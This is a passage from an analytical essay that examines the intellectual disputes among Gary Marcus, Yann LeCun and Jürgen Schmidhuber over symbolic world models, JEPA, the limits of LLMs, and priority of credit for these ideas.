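In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* (January 2026), Marcus supported LeCun's decision to leave Meta but doubted that LeCun understood what a world model has to be. Marcus wrote that it needs "explicit, structured, directly retrievable knowledge" about time, space, causality, people, places, objects and events. Without that knowledge, he sees no basis for formal reasoning and no way to fix hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make up.

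He had set out the idea in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), with an example from Doug Lenat. From 1984 Lenat led Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand as statements in logic. Cyc received the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* in this form and had to work out what Juliet would expect to happen if she drank the potion. Simplified, the reasoning is:

1. The potion makes a person look dead for 42 hours, and Juliet knows this.
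2. People who see someone who looks dead believe that the person is dead.
3. Families put their dead in the family tomb.
4. So Juliet expects her family to think she is dead and put her in the tomb, where she will wake up.

To reason about Romeo and Juliet, Cyc has to keep what is true separate from what each character believes, and track when things happen. Anyone can read its reasoning steps, and if somebody changes how long the potion lasts, the conclusion about when Juliet wakes also changes. An LLM can answer the same question today, but its parameters contain no such record to read or correct. Cyc's weakness, as Marcus acknowledged, is that people had supplied much of its model of the play in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to build its own model of the room from camera images.

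Marcus complains that JEPA is "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" with "not a whole lot to show for it" after several years at Meta. The second criticism was a little harsh even then, given the robot results, and researchers have since widely adopted the design. *JEPA Dots* (2026), a paper on robot control, cites at least eight other models with "JEPA" in their names. None of these models comes close to human-level AI, though, and Marcus's standard was whether the work was "earth-shaking".

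JEPA is partly interpretable. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to look for physical information inside video models, and found that they could tell possible events from impossible ones starting about a third of the way through the network. But Marcus asks for much more than information a classifier can detect, and on this point the evidence favours him. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, the encoder had the information about the ball, but the predictor lost it. A program that explicitly recorded "the ball is in the box" would keep that record until something moved the ball.

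### Does anyone have to build the symbols in?

LeCun replies that a network should learn such structure from data. He and Browning argued this in the magazine *Noema* in 2022, saying that people learn to use symbols through culture and a long adolescence. They also pointed to deep learning's record of overcoming supposed limits and warned readers "not to mistake hurdles for walls".

In his reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus agreed that a system might learn to manipulate symbols, and denied ever having said otherwise. But he argued that the system must start with either symbol manipulation itself or some unknown mechanism for learning it. His two main reasons were that the neural networks he had studied for his 2001 book failed to learn symbol manipulation, and that infants seem to have some of it before any culture could teach them. In his experiments,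 seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga ti ti", and then distinguished that pattern from others in syllables they had never heard.

Marcus also pointed out that LeCun's own convolutional networks owe their success to built-in structure. Engineers design the network to detect the same features everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn them separately for each position. This is a good argument for building in some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure should be symbolic. The infant experiments have a similar limit, because they show that babies generalise a pattern but not how they do it.

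In 2022, Marcus cited Minerva, a Google model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, as a sign that deep learning could not reliably acquire symbolic operations. LLMs now prove theorems, so they have by some means acquired a good deal of symbol manipulation. But Hou and colleagues found that when LLMs work without tools, their accuracy on long arithmetic still collapses beyond a certain length, whereas a rule over variables applies at any length. LeCun and Browning were right that deep learning could overcome the 2022 failures, but Marcus can still say that what the networks learned is less reliable than true symbol manipulation.

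### Is an LLM with tools neurosymbolic?

The usual remedy for this unreliability is to let the LLM write a program and have an interpreter run it. Marcus counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as neurosymbolic because it uses interpreters and other symbolic tools. This fits his *Noema* reply, where he defines a hybrid as any system that uses both symbols and neural networks.

By that definition, an LLM with a calculator is also a hybrid. Marcus's requirements for a world model are much stricter, and Claude Code doesn't come with an explicit store of facts about people, causes and places to reason from. An LLM chooses the tool, writes the input and determines what the output means, and the interpreter will carry out its mistakes. Interpreters had existed for decades before anyone could build such an agent. The new part was a large autoregressive model, which both men call insufficient.

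Marcus has a better case within programming. The files of a software project are explicit, structured and retrievable, and a compiler or a test can check formally whether a change breaks something. An agent working on those files has something like the world model Marcus describes, though of a very small world. LLMs do very well at programming, which is some evidence that symbolic checks help, but not that anyone can write down the rest of the world in the same form.

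Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how well symbolic methods work without any neural network. Their program, AlexNot, tries the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, with help from hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks at $0.000035 each.

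It reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard when combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with about 24% on its own. The combination seems to help, but the two scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain. LLMs are far ahead of both. Google announced a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, at a vastly higher cost per task. Case and Danger themselves don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

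In another of their experiments, a variant of AlexNot recovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements. Such an equation is a small world model by LeCun's definition, because it predicts how a state changes. It is also explicit, as Marcus demands, and the program found it in data without anyone writing it in. Nobody has yet done this for an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

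## Who made the critique first

Marcus criticised LLMs in public before LeCun did, and LeCun scoffed at him for it. But LeCun turned against LLMs earlier than Marcus now says, and largely for his own reasons. Other researchers were decades ahead of both men on world models.

### What Marcus had written by early 2022

Marcus's oldest line in the list of paired quotations he published in September 2022 comes from his 2012 *New Yorker* article. He granted that Hinton's deep learning was an improvement, but warned that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". LeCun used the same image in a September 2022 interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, saying that the field had built a ladder and wanted to go to the moon, but could not get there that way. Marcus was still quoting his own line in May 2023, in the slides *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*. He didn't invent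 the image either, since he had presented his line as a paraphrase of "an old parable".

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the paper LeCun called "mostly wrong", was a broader attack. Marcus argued that deep learning needed too much data and would have trouble with reasoning. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver, a good tool when hammers and wrenches are also needed.

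In October 2019 Marcus turned to LLMs, posting examples of GPT-2's errors and concluding that such models "don't develop robust representations of *how events unfold over time*". LeCun replied that Marcus was wrong and was fighting a rear-guard battle. This exchange is Marcus's best evidence, because it shows LeCun publicly opposing a criticism he later made himself. But Marcus quotes only a few words of the reply, too few to show whether LeCun was defending GPT-2 or dismissing Marcus's long campaign against neural networks.

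Four months later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus wrote that expecting cognitive models to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle". In March 2022 he questioned scaling at length in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article in the magazine *Nautilus*. LeCun then made fun of the title several times.

### From missing credit to "plagiarism of ideas"

Marcus read the ZDNET interview as a summary of his own work, and the next day he published a list pairing LeCun's statements with his own older ones. Some of the pairs match well. LeCun called current deep learning "necessary but not sufficient", which is close to Marcus's point about the screwdriver. Other pairs are weak. LeCun thought that reinforcement learning would never be enough for intelligence, but in the paired 2018 passage Marcus said only that it is misleading to credit the method with learning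 concepts.

At this stage Marcus wrote, "I won't accuse LeCun of plagiarism", because he thought LeCun had probably reached his conclusions honestly, after seeing current systems fail. But LeCun knew the 2018 paper, since he had attacked it, and Marcus was angry that he still gave it no credit.

In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, written after ChatGPT came out, Marcus reprinted answers about LLMs that LeCun had posted on Twitter that morning. He joked that he could have written nearly every word himself, and said he was ready to make peace if LeCun was. The essay most likely dates from early February 2023, since a reader's comment under it quotes somebody telling LeCun "You are on an offramp", apparently in reply to LeCun's thread of 4 February.

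The truce did not last. Probably in 2024, Marcus suggested on LinkedIn that LeCun had belatedly accepted some of his ideas, and LeCun asked which idea he meant. Marcus answered with his open letter, which lists many and ends by saying that the two should be allies. He promised to link to any rebuttal LeCun posted, but had not linked to one by November 2025. No other direct reply from LeCun to Marcus about credit is known from 2023 to 2025.

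In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* ran a profile of LeCun that, in Marcus's view, presented him as a lone genius. Marcus replied that LeCun had "originated exactly none" of the five ideas he was known for: convolutional networks, the criticism of LLMs, the criticism of scaling, the emphasis on common sense, and world models. He now called this "plagiarism of ideas", a term from the US Office of Research Integrity, which defines it as appropriating someone else's idea without crediting the originator.

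Much of the essay is about other people's claims to credit. Marcus names John McCarthy, a founder of AI who was working on common sense in the late 1950s, and Ernest Davis, who has worked on it for decades in LeCun's department. He also names the linguist Emily Bender, whose 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper criticised LLMs, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was combining neural networks with world models in 1990. Marcus also notes that Wei Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation, now the standard training method, in 1988, a year before LeCun published his. Zhang's paper was in Japanese with an English abstract, so LeCun may not have known of it.

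In November 2025 Marcus wrote that it remained to be seen whether LeCun's start-up would produce anything original. He was friendlier again in January 2026, when he wrote that the company was trying "something genuinely new" and saluted LeCun for it, although he still thought LeCun was building world models the wrong way.

### How LeCun has answered

In his best-known reply, LeCun told ZDNET in 2022 that Marcus was "not an AI person" but a psychologist who had done good experimental work and had never published a peer-reviewed paper on AI. The claim about publications was false, and ZDNET added a correction listing five peer-reviewed papers that Marcus had sent in. Two of them are about how a machine could reason about containers it knows very little about.

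In the same interview, LeCun disclaimed most of the credit Marcus accused him of claiming. He said a couple of the ideas in the design he had published that June might be new, but "I'm not claiming any priority on most of what I wrote". He added that the idea of choosing actions by minimising a cost came from control engineering of the late 1950s and early 1960s.

According to ZDNET, LeCun said he had argued in talks for seven or eight years that neither supervised learning, which needs labelled examples, nor reinforcement learning could reproduce how animals and humans learn. That dates his criticism to about 2014, after the *New Yorker* article but before Marcus's *Appraisal*. The criticism doesn't cover LLMs, because they learn mainly by self-supervised prediction, which LeCun was recommending instead.

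LeCun's route to JEPA also began with his own research. He said that until about 2020 he favoured models that generate the missing part of a video. He gave them up when this kind of training, which works well for words, failed on images. In September 2026 he gave a keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference. 雷峰网 published a transcript under a headline saying that JEPA did not come from nowhere, and one section heading refers to ten years of preaching.

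LeCun told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and claimed to have "said that from the beginning", as quoted in New Savanna's *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026).

### When LeCun turned against LLMs

Marcus gives a very different date in his 2025 essay, writing that LeCun fully changed his mind only at the end of 2022, after Galactica failed and ChatGPT succeeded. Galactica was an LLM for scientific text that Meta released in November 2022 and took down after three days. That month LeCun was still praising Meta's LLMs as "amazing work".

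Marcus's own essay of September 2022 contradicts this. It quotes LeCun and Browning, who had just written that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". In the ZDNET interview that same month, LeCun said that LLMs were missing essential pieces and that scaling was necessary but not sufficient. ChatGPT came out more than two months later.

LeCun made essentially the off-ramp claim even earlier. In October 2020 he wrote on Facebook, about GPT-3, that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like trying to reach the moon with high-altitude aircraft. This was two years before ChatGPT and one year after he had told Marcus that he was fighting a rear-guard battle.

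LeCun's praise for Galactica in November 2022 is consistent with his view that LLMs won't lead to human-level AI. He has always said that LLMs are useful, and he was praising Galactica as a tool for scientists. Marcus is right that LeCun became much louder after ChatGPT, and he suggests that the reason was commercial, since a rival's chatbot had eclipsed Meta's. But that is a poor explanation of the view itself, because LeCun had already stated it before then.

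LeCun's claim to have made the critique "from the beginning" still overstates his record. It is fair if the beginning is ChatGPT, and roughly fair if it is GPT-3, but his known public response to the critique of GPT-2 was to tell Marcus that he was wrong.

### Who was first on each point

The table gives the earliest date for each man on the evidence above, and the other people with a claim.

| Idea | Marcus | LeCun | Others |
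|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is not enough | 2012 | about 2014, by his own account | – |
| LLMs are not enough | October 2019 | October 2020 | Bender and colleagues, 2021 |
| Scaling LLMs is not enough | February 2020 | October 2020 | Bender and colleagues, 2021 |
| AI needs world models | 2019 | 2022, in his published design | control engineers, 1950s; Schmidhuber, 1990 |
| Errors compound token by token | no claim | 2023 | – |
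| JEPA | no claim | 2022 | Schmidhuber, 1992 |

Marcus publicly doubted scaling earlier than he claims. He writes that he was probably the first to do so, "back in 2022", but by then Bender and her co-authors had asked in the subtitle of their paper whether language models can be too big, and LeCun had posted his remark about aircraft. Marcus's line about waiting for a miracle predates both.

Marcus also has a good claim to having made first the narrower point that text alone will not give a machine common sense. In a 2015 review, he and Davis wrote that programs that rely on patterns of words, and have no information about how those words relate to reality, "seem unlikely to suffice". That same year, LeCun and his co-authors wrote in *Nature* that large networks perform the fast, intuitive inference behind everyday common sense.

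By 2022 LeCun agreed with the conclusion but argued for it differently. The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI* summarises his essay with Browning as saying that the limitation is in language, not AI. They argued that most of what people and animals know was never put into words, and that IKEA can use pictures alone to explain how to assemble furniture. This objection would not apply to a network that learns from video, but Marcus's still would, because he argues that neural networks lack explicit models of the world whatever they learn from.

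The idea of a world model is much older than this quarrel. DeSegur, in *The Eighty-Year Argument*, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out actions before taking them. Engineers later used mathematical models of this kind for planning, and in the late 1980s several groups trained neural networks as the models. Marcus claims only that his 2020 paper was perhaps the first long discussion of combining world models with LLMs. That may well be true, but LeCun wants to replace the LLM as the core of the system, so his programme doesn't follow from that paper.

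Marcus has never claimed credit for the compounding-error argument, which has held up worst of all the parts of the critique. It is also the part most clearly attributable to LeCun, who contributed by applying ordinary probability to LLMs.

### Schmidhuber's claim to JEPA

Schmidhuber has a more specific complaint than Marcus. He says that JEPA is "essentially identical" to a system called Predictability Maximization, or PMAX, which he and Daniel Prelinger built in 1992. As Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* describes its simplest version, two networks receive different but related inputs:

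1. One network turns its input into a representation.
2. The other network learns to predict that representation from its own.
3. The first network makes its representation easier to predict, but has to keep enough information about its input, which prevents collapse.

DeSegur finds that JEPA and PMAX share this basic pattern but differ in purpose, in how they prevent collapse, and in computing power, by a factor of roughly 10,000. He also finds that none of the main JEPA papers cites PMAX.

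LeCun has mostly answered with examples of even older work. In July 2022 he wrote on OpenReview, a site where researchers comment on each other's papers, that neither he nor Schmidhuber had invented trainable world models, and he listed people who had used neural networks for this in the 1980s. According to DeSegur, Schmidhuber doesn't dispute that. But LeCun's reply is about world models in general, and the complaint about PMAX concerns a particular design.

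LeCun has been sarcastic about PMAX itself. He wrote that he had written down f(x) = 0 in high school, that every theory is a special case of it, and that he had therefore invented everything. PMAX is a specific design with published experiments, and anyone can compare it with JEPA part by part, so the joke doesn't work against it as it would against a vague claim.

JEPA may also have roots in LeCun's own early work. Apolo, a technology company, traces it to the Siamese networks of 1993, which LeCun helped invent. These use two identical networks to encode two inputs so that a program can compare them. They came a year after PMAX and had no predictor, so Schmidhuber has the earlier claim to that part of the design.

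The priority dispute reflects a disagreement about what earns credit. LeCun told ZDNET that having an idea is only the first step, and that someone must then make it work on a toy problem, make it work on a real one, explain why it works, and put it to use. In April 2026 he said more bluntly, "Ideas are a dime a dozen." Schmidhuber replied to ZDNET that the inventor should get credit for inventing and the populariser for popularising. According to Analytics India Magazine, he also remarked that Einstein did not build GPS.

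Schmidhuber has the stronger argument on citation. LeCun's chain is a good reason to give most of the credit for working JEPA models to the people who built them, but it doesn't justify leaving out the 1992 paper, which would take up only one line in a bibliography.

### What LeCun owed Marcus

The definition of plagiarism Marcus uses requires that LeCun took the ideas from somebody. In 2022 Marcus thought LeCun had reached them independently, and his 2025 essay adds more ideas and more neglected predecessors but no evidence that LeCun took anything from him. LeCun certainly knew some of Marcus's work, but he attributes his change of mind to failed experiments with images and to the narrowness of language, neither of which depends on Marcus.

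Scholars are usually expected to cite earlier work they know of that makes the same point, even if they didn't borrow from it. By that standard, LeCun and Browning should have credited Marcus in their 2022 essay on the limits of language, because Marcus had published its main conclusion two years earlier and LeCun had argued with him about LLMs in public. The case for crediting Marcus is weaker for tweets and interviews, where hardly anyone cites sources. It is weaker still for world models, because LeCun's 2022 paper cites Craik and the control engineers, who have a much better claim to the idea than Marcus does.

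Marcus's claim to have been first has met the same objection. A commenter on his newsletter wrote that most researchers who study the limits of LLMs don't go to the press to voice their doubts, and that calling oneself first because of media coverage is also plagiarism of ideas. The charge is too harsh, since Marcus names several predecessors in the 2025 essay. But he says there only that he was "likely" the first to challenge LLMs, and his evidence is a record of his exchanges with LeCun, not a search of the research literature.
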